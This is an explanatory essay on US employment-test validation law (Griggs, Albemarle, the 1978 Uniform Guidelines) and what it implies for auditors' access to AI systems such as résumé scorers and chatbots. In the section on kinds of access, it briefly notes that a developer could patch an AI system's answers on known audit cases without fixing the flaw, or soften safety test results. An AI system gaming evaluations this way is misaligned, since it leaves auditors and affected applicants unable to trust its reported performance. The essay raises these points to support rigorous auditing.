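# What Hiring-Test Validation Law Teaches About Audit Access to AI Systems

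## Hiring tests, validation and the kinds of access an auditor can have

Hiring-test validation means gathering evidence that a test, interview or other screening device picks out people who can do the job. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, an employer whose test screens out one protected group much more than another has had to show that the test relates to the work. Employers, test publishers, rejected applicants and government agencies have argued ever since over who may see the test, the scores and the research behind them.

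Companies that build AI systems now make similar claims, such as that a résumé scorer treats men and women alike or that a chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon. Charlotte Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, reduces the civil rights inquiry to whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and applies that question to machine-scored résumés as much as to older tests. Burrows once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. Anyone outside the company who tries to answer that question must first work out what they need to see to check a claim, whether the claim is about a 1970s aptitude test or a 2026 language model.

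### Selection procedures and adverse impact

The legal term "selection procedure" covers much more than written tests. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of official questions and answers on the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, applies it to interviews, application forms, work samples, physical requirements and performance during a probationary period. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which polices companies that sell to the government, added credit checks and evaluations of voice quality in a 2019 list. It also wrote that it examines AI-scored games and video interviews for adverse impact, as it does other selection procedures. A résumé scorer is a selection procedure, just as a typing test is, because an employer uses the result to decide whom to hire.

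Discrimination through a selection procedure can be intentional, which lawyers call disparate treatment. In an example from an EEOC fact sheet on age discrimination, an employer makes only applicants over 50 take a physical agility test because it believes older people are less able. Adverse impact, which courts call "disparate impact", occurs when everyone takes the same test and one group fails far more often, even if nobody intends harm. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a unanimous Supreme Court held that Title VII also prohibits this unless the employer can tie the test to job performance. Evidence of intent tends to come from memos and testimony, whereas evidence of adverse impact starts with counting how many people in each group pass or fail.

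Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and the employer selects 60 from A and 40 from B. The selection rates are 60% and 40%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the impact ratio:

40% ÷ 60% = 0.67

Under the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. This employer falls below that threshold and would have needed to select 48 people from group B to meet it.

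The agencies call this a rule of thumb, and their own examples show why. In one, an employer selects three of 20 men (15%) and one of 10 women (10%). The ratio is again 0.67, yet the agencies would not ask for validity evidence on those numbers alone, because four selections are too few. If the employer had selected one fewer man and one more woman, the women's rate would be double the men's.

A significance test separates the two cases. For pools of 30 or more people, the OFCCP divides the gap between the two selection rates by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. It treats a result of 2.0 or more as significant. The result is about 2.8 for the 60-and-40 employer and about 0.4 for the employer with four selections.

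The rule can also miss adverse impact. The agencies imagine a ban on applicants with arrest records that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic whites nationwide. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, for a ratio of 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is very large and the ban disqualifies Hispanic applicants at two and a half times the rate of non-Hispanic whites.

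All of these figures come from counts of who applied and who got through, not from how anyone later performed at work, so an impact ratio cannot show whether the test predicts performance. Given enough applicants, an employer who hired by lottery would get a ratio near 1 but learn nothing about the applicants. A demanding welding test might produce a ratio of 0.67 and still pick out the best welders. The EEOC questions and answers treat a low ratio only as grounds for an initial inference and a request for more information. The EEOC's later technical assistance on hiring algorithms makes the same distinction, covering the measurement of impact but not validity.

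Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer need not validate hiring procedures that have no adverse impact. A worthless test can therefore go unexamined for years if its results are balanced across groups.

### Three kinds of validity evidence

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular use of a score. It is a property of that use more than of the test. According to the EEOC questions and answers, a procedure that is valid for a job in one place may be invalid for another job, or for the same job elsewhere. The Guidelines recognize three ways to demonstrate validity, all taken from the American Psychological Association.

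Criterion-related evidence is statistical evidence that test scores track job performance. A warehouse might give 200 order pickers a test of speed and accuracy, then compare each person's score with the number of orders they fill correctly in an hour. The hourly figure is the criterion, the measure of job performance that the employer checks the scores against. The usual summary is a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two measurements rise and fall together, with 0 for no straight-line relation and 1 for a perfect one. At a coefficient of 0.3, high scorers would tend to fill more orders, but with many exceptions, since the scores would account for only about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in output.

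Content evidence shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist's job. The employer does not need data on how hires later perform, but does need a careful description of the job to show that the test covers important parts of it. A résumé scorer would probably have trouble qualifying this way, because a résumé describes past work and does not sample the new job.

An employer relying on construct evidence must show that the test measures an underlying trait, called a construct, and that the trait matters for doing the job well. The agencies' example of a construct is honesty. If a store gives would-be cashiers an honesty questionnaire, showing that it measures honesty is the harder part, because it may mostly measure skill at guessing which answers the store wants.

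To check a criterion-related study, an outsider needs individual test scores matched to individual performance records, plus an explanation of where the performance figures came from. To check a content study, they need the test questions and the job analysis. A certificate is not enough in either case. According to the EEOC questions and answers, an unsupported assertion that a test is valid is not evidence, even when it comes from a federal official. The OFCCP does not accept test sellers' claims that their products are "validated".

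### The three-step argument in court

Validation matters most when somebody sues. The sequence of proof in an adverse-impact case has been part of Title VII since Congress amended it in 1991, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets it out from the statute:

1. The challenger shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
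2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

In a lawsuit over a résumé scorer, the challenger first needs records of who applied, which group each person belongs to and who passed. At the second step, the employer presents its validation study, which the challenger must read to dispute. The third step requires the most information. The challenger might propose the same scorer with one feature (an input variable, such as the length of gaps between jobs) removed. They would then need more than selection counts to show that more members of the affected group would pass and that the scores would still predict performance about as well.

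Lawyers disagree about how much proof each step requires. The EEOC questions and answers reject the view that an employer need only show some rational connection between test and job. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, took the opposite position in June 2026. On its reading, tests are presumed to be job-related, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the challenger's alternative must work equally well, including on cost. The Office argues on constitutional grounds that a heavier burden would push employers to hire by race to keep their numbers balanced. If courts accept that reading, an employer could satisfy the second step with very little evidence, which would leave an outsider little to inspect.

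They have not had to accept it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face liability. The Guidelines are in a weaker position. OPM, the federal personnel office, cited the opinion when it removed references to them from its regulations, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. The three steps would survive a rescission because they are in the statute.

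### Four kinds of access

People who audit AI systems argue over "access", much as trial lawyers argue over which documents the other side must hand over. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms from software testing that describe a system as a more or less transparent box, and adds a fourth for everything around the box. The table applies the paper's definitions to a résumé scorer and a chatbot.

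| Access | With a résumé scorer, the auditor can | With a chatbot, the auditor can |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: send inputs and see outputs, nothing else | submit résumés and read the recommendations | type prompts and read the replies |
| Grey-box: see some of what lies behind the output | also see the probability behind each yes or no | also see the probability the model gave to each possible next word |
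| White-box: inspect the internals, meaning the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the values it computes between input and output | trace how each feature moves the score | study the model's internal activity during a reply, or train it further to look for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box: see material around the model | read the training data, the list of features and the validation study | read training data, source code, internal test results and logs |

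Each of the first three kinds of access includes the ones before it, so an auditor with white-box access can do everything the other two allow. Outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor could have all of a model's weights without seeing its training data, or could read extensive documentation without ever querying the model.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. They regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because queries produce evidence about the specific system a company will release. Training data alone can't provide that evidence, because developers can build many models from the same data, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness. So an auditor who finds hardly any women among the past hires in a résumé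 scorer's training data has good reason to suspect bias, but still has to test the scorer.

Cen and Alur concede that queries reveal little about developers' intentions or practices. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" in one of the formulas that ranked its News Feed. This amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. They suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the choice or drop it. They have the benefit of hindsight, but somebody with the right document could have read the weighting.

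Casper and colleagues are less comfortable with black-box audits. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the findings depend on what the auditor thinks to try, and a developer who knows the test can correct the answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. For example, an auditor might send a résumé scorer pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's first name, and find equal scores. The scorer could still mark down graduates of women's colleges, which the auditor would miss by varying only the names. Cen and Alur also say that black-box access will not suffice in every context, so the two papers differ mainly over how readily an auditor should get more access.

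The terms for these kinds of access have no settled definitions. Cen and Alur extend "white-box" to source code and the training procedure, but typically not to training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes training data in white-box access and counts a deployed system's logs as grey-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes further training of the model on the evaluator's own data in grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. An auditor who reports "grey-box access" may therefore have read some logs or trained the model further. Casper and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for a comparison with hiring tests because it separates access to a model from access to records about it, and a validation study is a record about a hiring test.

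Those records also matter for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of such systems rely on public information and public products. An outsider can rarely learn from these under what conditions a company ran its safety tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Running more prompts would not help, because the evidence for a company's claim that its internal tests found no danger is in the test records. Similarly, an auditor with access to every weight in the résumé scorer could explain exactly how it reached each score and still not know whether high scorers do the job better, because that evidence is in the employer's personnel files.

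## 1963 to 1975: courts begin to examine employers' validation studies

### Motorola and the testing clause

In July 1963 Leon Myart, a Black man with training in radio and television repair, applied to a Motorola plant near Chicago for a job testing and adjusting television sets. A receptionist gave him a five-minute written test called General Ability Test No. 10. Applicants needed a score of six to go further. Motorola recorded a four for Myart, and he heard nothing more. He filed a complaint with the Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission, the state's job discrimination agency, saying that he had passed and Motorola had rejected him because of his race.

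The hearing examiner ruled for Myart in February 1964. He found that Myart had passed the test and that it was unfair to "culturally deprived" applicants in general. For the second finding, he relied on books and articles that neither side had offered in evidence. He ordered Motorola to hire Myart and stop using the test. Kovarsky (1966), in *The Harlequinesque Motorola Decision and Its Implications*, thought the ban was unwise and possibly beyond the examiner's powers, since Illinois law limited the examiner to the complaint. He wrote that few state rulings on job discrimination had caused so much public controversy.

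The Senate was debating the Civil Rights Act that spring, and the order alarmed members who feared that the bill would outlaw testing. Chief Justice Warren Burger later recounted the episode in his *Griggs* opinion. John Tower of Texas proposed an amendment to protect "professionally developed ability tests". Clifford Case of New Jersey, one of the bill's managers, objected that it would let an employer give any test, good or bad, as long as a professional had designed it. The Senate rejected the amendment and two days later adopted a substitute from Tower, which became section 703(h) of Title VII. The clause lets an employer act on the results of "any professionally developed ability test", provided that the test is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". Senators on both sides accepted this wording, partly because it did not settle whether an employer who gave an irrelevant test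 in good faith was using it to discriminate.

In November 1964 the commission dropped the ban because Myart had never complained about the test itself, and awarded him $1,000 instead. A Chicago court then held that the commission had no power to award money. In 1966 the Illinois Supreme Court also overturned the finding that Motorola had discriminated.

By then the dispute had narrowed to whether Myart scored a four or at least a six, and Motorola no longer had his answer sheet. The company tested 20,000 applicants a year and destroyed their answer sheets after transferring the scores to punch cards. Myart's card recorded a four. A commission investigator had given him the same test two months later and reported a seven, but the commission never produced that answer sheet either. The judges relied on testimony from the test's co-author that people tend to gain two or three points on a retake,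 which made a four in July compatible with a seven in September. They accepted that the destruction of the answer sheet could count against Motorola, which knew about the complaint at the time, but found the suspicion too weak to prove the charge.

### The EEOC guidelines and *Griggs*

The EEOC published its interpretation of the testing clause on August 24, 1966. It wrote that a "professionally developed" test fairly measures the knowledge or skills that the particular job requires, and that a test does not qualify merely because somebody who claims expertise prepared it. The agency's 1970 guidelines also required employers to have data showing that a test was "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior".

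The 1970 guidelines also specified some of the documents employers had to provide. Under a rule that Justice William Brennan quoted in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Washington v. Davis* (1976), an employer that checked test scores against ratings had to include the rating forms and the instructions to the raters in its evidence. It also had to describe the criterion fully and base it on a careful analysis of the job. An employer that followed the rule would give an outsider enough to judge both the criterion and its correlation with test scores.

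Duke Power had no validation study. Its Dan River power station in North Carolina employed 95 people, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company kept Black workers in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. Since 1955 it had required a high school diploma of new hires in every department except Labor, and in 1965 it extended that rule to workers who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new hires outside Labor to pass two tests, the Wonderlic Personnel Test of general intelligence and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. From September, current workers without a diploma could qualify for a transfer by passing the tests instead. The company set the passing scores near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have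 failed.

Burger cited figures on the impact in his footnotes. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school, an impact ratio of 0.35. In a separate EEOC case, 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett, a ratio of 0.10.

A Duke Power vice president testified that the company had expected the requirements to improve the overall quality of its workforce. But the justices had evidence that the plant had been running well without the diploma rule. White employees who had joined before the rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily, and promotion records showed that from July 1965 to November 1966 the share of non-graduates among promoted white workers nearly matched their share of the white workforce.

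The Court adopted the EEOC's reading of the testing clause and put the burden of proof on the employer, regardless of its intentions. A test had to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The contrary view had support in a memorandum, relied on by the court of appeals, in which Case and his co-manager, Joseph Clark, told the Senate that an employer could set his qualifications as high as he liked. Burger answered that the same two senators had later written of "applicable job qualifications", and that the two memoranda did not conflict. (In a 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel interpreted *Griggs* as requiring far less of employers.) Because no validation study was before them, the justices did not have to decide how good a study must be.

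### A validation study made in twenty weeks

Courts got the opportunity to examine validation studies in a case about a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. The Albemarle Paper Company organized the mill's roughly 100 jobs into lines of progression, in which workers started at the bottom and moved up by seniority and ability. It strictly segregated these lines by race until 1964. From 1963, it required applicants for 13 of the better lines to pass two kinds of test. The Revised Beta Examination was a nonverbal test from the First World War, designed for people who could not read or did not speak English. The Wonderlic, used in versions A and B, was a short verbal test of general mental ability. *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis*, a set of class notes, gives the passing scores as 100 on the Beta and 17 or 18 on the Wonderlic.

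Black employees sued Albemarle Paper Company in August 1966. The company wrote in its Supreme Court brief that its managers "promptly" hired Joseph Tiffin, an industrial psychologist at Purdue University, after *Griggs* (Albemarle Paper Company, 1975). The Court decided *Griggs* on March 8, 1971, and the Albemarle trial opened on July 26, so Tiffin had at most twenty weeks to validate tests that the mill had been using for eight years.

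A detailed account of his work comes from a brief on the workers' side by the United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, *Albemarle Paper Company and Halifax Local No. 245, United Papermakers and Paperworkers* (1975). Tiffin used a "concurrent" design, meaning that he studied people already in the jobs instead of following new hires. He proceeded in four steps:

1. He picked ten groups of jobs from eight of the ladders, putting neighboring jobs together. One group combined caustic operators with lime kiln operators.
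2. He collected the workers' scores on the Beta, Wonderlic A and Wonderlic B.
3. Two supervisors ranked the workers in each group against one another.
4. He correlated the scores with the rankings, separately for each test and each job group.

Tiffin concluded that the mill could reasonably use the tests for hiring and promotion in most of its jobs. His results take up eight pages of the printed court record. The trial judge, who toured the mill for a day, found the tests "job related". The court of appeals reversed his ruling, and in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the study was "materially defective".

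### Four defects and the records that exposed them

The Court gave four reasons, none of which an auditor would have found by recalculating Tiffin's correlations.

Tiffin accurately reported significant correlations for at least one of the three tests in nine of the ten job groups. But Albemarle required applicants to pass the Beta and one of the Wonderlics, and the group-by-group results on the next page of the record support that combination in only two groups. The Court called the results an "odd patchwork". To see this mismatch, a reader needed the full table and the company's passing rule as well as Tiffin's summary. The reader also needed a list of the ladders where the company used the tests to see that Tiffin had covered only eight of the 13.

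Albemarle answered that it hired people into a common pool and could not predict which ladder would need them, so everyone had to qualify for every ladder. The United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission replied that such convenience is not the "business necessity" that *Griggs* demands. The pool explains why the company wanted one rule for all jobs, but it gives no reason to think that the rule picked good workers for the eight job groups where the combination had failed.

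The uneven results may be due as much to small samples as to bad tests. Quimbee's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, a study aid for law students, gives the sample as 105 employees, or about ten per job group. In a group of ten, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A moderately predictive test would reach that level in some groups and not in others by chance. The study was still inadequate because Albemarle had the burden of proof, but the small groups make its results weaker evidence that the tests were worthless.

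The supervisors' rankings were a deeper problem. Tiffin's criterion was their opinion, setting attitude aside, of "just how well the guy can do the job when he's feeling right". The Court objected that nobody could know what the supervisors had in mind. One might have ranked workers on speed and another on care. The wording of the instruction exposed this defect, and the government's lawyers appear to have taken that wording from the trial testimony, not from Tiffin's eight pages. A summary giving a coefficient and the words "supervisor ratings" would not have revealed the defect, because the calculation is the same whatever the supervisors were thinking about.

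Tiffin testified that he had done no job analysis, which would have broken each job down into its tasks and the skills they require. He had spent about half a day at the mill, without written job descriptions, and had spoken to no supervisors while there. He did not know who had given the tests, or whether the supervisors had seen the scores before they ranked people. The United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission used an example to explain why these omissions matter even when the correlations are high. Suppose a job needs dexterity and concentration, but supervisors reward speed, and the test also measures speed. Scores will then correlate closely with rankings even though the test selects the wrong people.

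Albemarle Paper Company argued that a written job analysis was unnecessary once test scores had been shown to correlate with ratings of actual performance, and that courts should not presume supervisors to be prejudiced. The second argument has some force because nearly everyone in the sample was white, so racial prejudice could hardly have produced the correlations. But a fair-minded supervisor can still rank people on the wrong criteria, and the company had no document showing that these two supervisors had not done so.

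The Court also objected that Tiffin had taken his groups mostly from the middle and top of the job ladders, while new hires started at the bottom. A chart in the company's brief shows about ten jobs between a laborer in the woodyard and the operator of the large crane. Tiffin testified that workers would reach the higher jobs if they stayed long enough. The EEOC guidelines allowed this justification only where most new hires would probably move up within a reasonable time. The court of appeals could not decide whether that was so because it found too little evidence of how long promotion took.

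A summary of the study could have revealed this defect if it listed the job titles, because anyone with a chart of the promotion ladders would have noticed that the entry-level jobs were missing. A summary that mentioned only "ten job groups" would have hidden it. Finding out whether the gap mattered would have been harder, because it required the promotion histories of past hires.

The last objection concerned the people in the sample. They were experienced and, in the Court's description, white (Quimbee counts four Black employees among the 105), whereas the applicants who took the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. A careful reader can infer experience from a phrase such as "105 current employees", but needs a roster, or at least a count by race, to learn the sample's racial makeup. With only four Black workers, even the complete data could not have shown whether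 the tests predicted performance equally well for Black and white workers. There were so few because the company had kept Black workers off the better job ladders until a few years earlier.

The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide on a remedy, and left open the possibility that Albemarle could keep using the tests provisionally while it ran a new study. Two justices, Harry Blackmun and Burger, thought the majority had relied too heavily on the EEOC guidelines, although Burger had given those guidelines "great deference" in *Griggs*. Four federal agencies later issued common rules on validation evidence in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines.

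### Training scores in *Washington v. Davis*

A year after *Albemarle*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted much weaker evidence. Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a test of verbal ability that the federal government used for many jobs. Black applicants failed at four times the rate of white applicants. Two rejected applicants sued under the Constitution, and the Court held that unequal results alone do not violate it. The Court then applied standards similar to those of Title VII to the statutory question.

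A federal study had found that Test 21 scores correlated with recruits' average marks at the end of their 17-week training course. The majority accepted that correlation as sufficient, whether or not the test predicted performance in police work. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, thought reading ability was plainly relevant to policing.

Brennan pointed out in his dissent that the training examinations were not in the record, so nobody could tell what the marks measured. Every recruit passed the course, and those who struggled got help until they did. Even the Civil Service Commission, which had developed Test 21 and was defending its use, told the Court that the evidence did not establish whether the marks properly measured success in training or whether the training was relevant to the job. Because the study reported results for white and Black officers separately,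 Brennan could also see that Test 21 predicted job performance for white officers but not for Black officers.

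## 1978 to 1991: the Uniform Guidelines and the examination of each part of a hiring process

*Albemarle* and *Washington v. Davis* gave employers different guidance, and the federal agencies that policed hiring had issued their own guidelines. On August 25, 1978, the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice replaced those guidelines with one text, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), now in the Code of Federal Regulations. Much of it is in effect an early specification of audit evidence, covering the counts an employer should keep, the contents of a validation study and the files an investigator may ask for.

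Its legal force depends on the employer. Richard Fischer, who once directed testing at the OFCCP, explained in SHRM's *Clearing Up Misconceptions About the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* that it binds only federal contractors. For other employers it is guidance, though courts routinely refer to it when they judge a test. (The EEOC plans to rescind it, but its published agenda, as Ogletree Deakins (2026) points out, is a statement of intent and not a change in the law.)

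According to the EEOC questions and answers, an enforcement officer first checks whether the hiring process as a whole has an adverse impact on any group. If it does, the officer works out which steps have one, asks for validity evidence on those steps and passes it to specialists. An employer cannot get a study approved in advance, because the agencies will not review one without knowing how the employer uses the procedure and how each group fares. The duty to validate arises only after adverse impact appears, so the inquiry depends on a count of the applicants.

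### Impact records and the cost of not keeping them

Under section 4A, employers should keep records that show how each group fares under their selection procedures, and have them available for inspection. Those with very many applicants may keep a sample. Under section 15A, an employer should check each job for adverse impact at least once a year, for every group that makes up 2% or more of the local labor force. If the whole process has an adverse impact, the employer should also collect figures for each component, and continue for two years after the impact disappears. Firms with 100 or fewer employees may instead keep yearly counts of applicants, hires, promotions and terminations, plus a list of the procedures they used.

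All of this requires the employer to know which group each applicant belongs to. The EEOC questions and answers allow employers to log this by sight when people apply in person. For other applicants, they suggest a self-identification form that the employer stores apart from the application. The employer has to collect this information when people apply, because an auditor who had only the résumés years later would have to guess race and sex from names.

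Section 4D reduces an employer's incentive to keep no data, which would prevent an investigator from computing an impact ratio. If an employer has no impact data and a group's share of the workers in a job is smaller than its share of the relevant labor market, the agencies may infer that the selection process has an adverse impact. Suppose women hold 4% of a factory's machinist jobs but make up 15% of the area's machinists, and the factory has thrown away its applicant records. The agencies may infer an adverse impact on women without measuring it, and the factory then needs evidence that its selection process is valid.

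The inference is optional and requires both conditions. A factory whose workforce matches the local labor market faces no inference under section 4D for discarding its records, even if one of its tests screens out women and a later step offsets the effect. The rule also would not have recovered Leon Myart's answer sheet from Motorola, because it covers group statistics, not individual test papers. But it does move the risk of a missing record from the applicant to the employer, which the Illinois judges had been unwilling to do in Myart's case.

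### Studies from vendors

Many employers buy their tests. Section 7A lets them rely on research by a test's publisher or another employer, but they remain responsible for meeting the Guidelines. Before buying, an employer should make sure that the publisher has the evidence and that it "will be made available to the user" if the agencies ask. The employer may have little leverage to demand this after signing the contract. According to SHRM, courts hold the employer, not the seller, liable for illegal use of a test.

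Section 7B sets three conditions for borrowing a criterion-related study. The study must clearly show that the procedure is valid. Job analyses at both workplaces must show that the people studied performed substantially the same major work behaviors as the buyer's employees. The study must also include evidence on fairness for each group that forms a significant part of the buyer's labor market, although a buyer who cannot feasibly run a fairness study may use the borrowed research in the meantime. Section 7D adds that a buyer may not rely on outside research if other differences between the workplaces would probably affect validity significantly.

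A hospital that buys a résumé scorer to hire ward clerks therefore could not simply file the vendor's study of call-center workers. It would need to know the makeup of the vendor's sample, and it would need the vendor's job analysis so that it could compare the two jobs. Section 15E would also require it to attach or describe in detail any unpublished study that is its only evidence. If the vendor withholds the research as a trade secret, the hospital cannot meet its legal duty.

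In Section 9A, the agencies also listed what they would not accept in place of evidence of validity: the reputation of a test, its author or its publisher, along with descriptive labels such as "leadership inventory", promotional literature, figures on how many people use the product, testimonials, and the credentials of sellers or consultants. Section 9B encourages professional supervision of testing, but not as a substitute for documented evidence. The EEOC had taken much the same position on expert-made tests in 1966.

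### Results inflated by chance

A genuine study with real data can still mislead. Section 14B(5) generally counts a test as related to job performance if a correlation at least as strong would turn up by luck no more than one time in 20. A consultant who tries many tests will eventually get lucky. With 20 independent questionnaire items that have nothing to do with the job, the chance that at least one passes is:

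1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If the consultant reports only the successful item, the reader sees a respectable result. Section 14B(7) warns against this, and also against a less obvious version that involves weights. When a researcher combines several measures into one score, a standard method picks the weights that best fit the workers in the sample. Some of that fit is accidental. If none of the measures has any real relation to performance, a fitted score will still appear to explain, on average, this share of the variation in performance:

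number of measures ÷ (number of workers − 1)

With ten worthless measures and 51 workers, the measures would appear to explain 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, of the variation. That is a correlation of about 0.45, higher than many valid tests achieve. A résumé scorer with 300 worthless features, fitted in the same way to 1,001 past hires, would appear to explain 30%. With 10,001 past hires the figure falls to 3%, which is why section 14B(7) lists a large sample as one safeguard. The other is cross-validation, in which the researcher fixes the weights on one group of workers and then tests them on a different group, where the accidental part of the fit does not carry over.

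To detect the problem, an auditor needs to know how many measures the researchers tried, how they set the weights, and whether the reported result comes from the same workers they used to set those weights. Neither the final coefficient nor black-box access to the finished scorer reveals this information.

In a large sample, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. Among 400 workers, a correlation of 0.1 is significant but accounts for only 1% of the variation in performance. Section 14B(6) sets no minimum correlation, but the agencies said they would look closely at an employer who relies on a weak correlation from a large study when the test has a large adverse impact. With enough past hires, almost any feature will pass a significance test, so the size of the correlation is more useful for judging a modern scorer.

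### What a study report must contain

Section 15B lists what the report of a criterion-related study should include. Several items correspond to flaws in Joseph Tiffin's study of the Albemarle mill.

| Section | Contents of the report or file | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| 15B(3) | How the researchers analyzed the job and why they counted some duties as important | Whether the criterion reflects the work |
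| 15B(5) | A full description of the criterion, with rating forms and instructions to raters | Whether supervisors were judging the same thing |
| 15B(6) | How the researchers chose the sample, and the size of each race, sex and ethnic group in it | Whether the results are likely to hold for applicants |
| 15B(7) | The procedure itself, "completely and explicitly described or attached" | Whether the employer uses what the researchers studied |
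| 15B(8) | Every relationship the researchers investigated, overall and by group, with uncorrected correlations | Whether they selected good results or depended on adjustments |
| 15B(9) | The alternatives they investigated and the impact of each | Whether a less discriminatory alternative exists |
| 15B(10) | Cutoff scores, weights and the evidence for the weighted total | Whether the evidence supports the actual use |
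| 15B(11) | Each worker's test score, criterion score, age, sex, race or ethnic group and job experience | Whether the calculations are right |

The uncorrected correlations matter because researchers often adjust a result upward to account for unreliable ratings or a narrow range of scores. The adjustment may be justified, but if it raises a correlation from 0.25 to 0.50, readers should know that half the final figure comes from the researcher's assumptions.

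Under section 15B(7), the report on a study of a commercially available test should identify the test by title, form and publisher. That was probably adequate for a printed test, because everyone who has the same form of the Wonderlic has the same questions. But a software vendor can change a scorer's weights and keep the product name, so the title doesn't identify the procedure that the researchers studied. The weights that section 15B(10) calls for would supply much of the missing information.

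Those weights also have to match what the employer does. The EEOC questions and answers explain that research supporting one set of weights does not support another, and that a study of a passing score does not justify ranking everyone who passed. In one example, a warehouse job requires workers to lift 50 pounds, and nothing suggests that people who can lift more do the job better. The employer may reject people who cannot lift 50 pounds but may not rank the others by strength. An employer who ranks applicants from 1 to 500 by résumé score would similarly need evidence that people near the top do the job better than people in the middle.

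Employers keep the individual records described in section 15B(11) until a compliance agency requests them. The records omit names and social security numbers but include the ratings each worker received from each rater. An agency can use them to recompute every correlation and look for a supervisor whose ratings differ oddly from those of other supervisors.

They also allow a check that selection counts cannot provide. Under section 14B(8), a test may be unfair when one group scores lower than another but does the job equally well. In the agencies' example, one group averages 40 and another averages 50, but both do the job equally well. A cutoff of 45 would exclude many capable people from the lower-scoring group.

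### Essential items and missing ones

The drafters marked most items in section 15B "essential". Under section 15A(3)(c), the agencies treat a report that lacks an essential item as incomplete unless the employer shows that the information was unavailable for reasons beyond its control, or irrelevant because of special circumstances of the study. The labels are a little odd, since a contact person's telephone number is essential but an account of the steps taken to ensure accurate data is only desirable. The individual records are not essential to the report either, although the agencies call them a necessary part of the study.

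An employer may still submit an incomplete report, and the agencies will judge whether it is good enough. If they decide that it isn't, the procedure remains unvalidated and the employer can't use validation as a defense. Section 3A then treats the procedure as discriminatory if it has an adverse impact, unless the employer can justify it in another way.

In *Gulino v. Board of Education*, Black and Latino teachers in New York City challenged a liberal arts test that the state required for a teaching license. A trial judge ruled for the Board in 2003, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2006 because she had applied too lenient a standard of validity. In 2015 another judge, Kimba Wood, ruled against the second version of the test. She found that its developer had started from the premise that all teachers should understand the liberal arts, rather than from the tasks that teachers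 perform. Complete development records would not have saved that version, because the job analysis itself was inadequate, so the 2015 ruling is better evidence for why an auditor should read the job analysis than for what happens when an employer loses it.

### The search for alternatives

Under Section 3B, an employer who runs a validation study should also look for suitable alternatives with less adverse impact, something Tiffin never attempted. If an alternative is about as valid, the employer should use it. The EEOC questions and answers give the example of a test under which Black applicants succeed at half the white rate, and an alternative that raises the figure to two-thirds. The search only has to be reasonable. Once the study is complete, the employer generally need not look again until a new study is due, unless somebody presents a specific alternative with good evidence behind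 it.

Fischer calls the duty to investigate alternatives a misconception, and complains that the OFCCP enforced it anyway when it cited Gordon Food Services in 2016, in a case that settled for $1.85 million. The Guidelines contradict him, since section 3B makes the search part of a validity study and section 15B(9) marks the results as essential. His argument about incentives is stronger. In a 2005 case against Ford over a test for apprentices, the company produced acceptable validation evidence, but the EEOC responded with an alternative that Ford had itself developed and decided not to use. An employer that searches for alternatives creates records that its opponents can later use. If an auditor asks only for existing documents, an employer that never searched may look better than one that did.

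### Complaints about cost and outdated science

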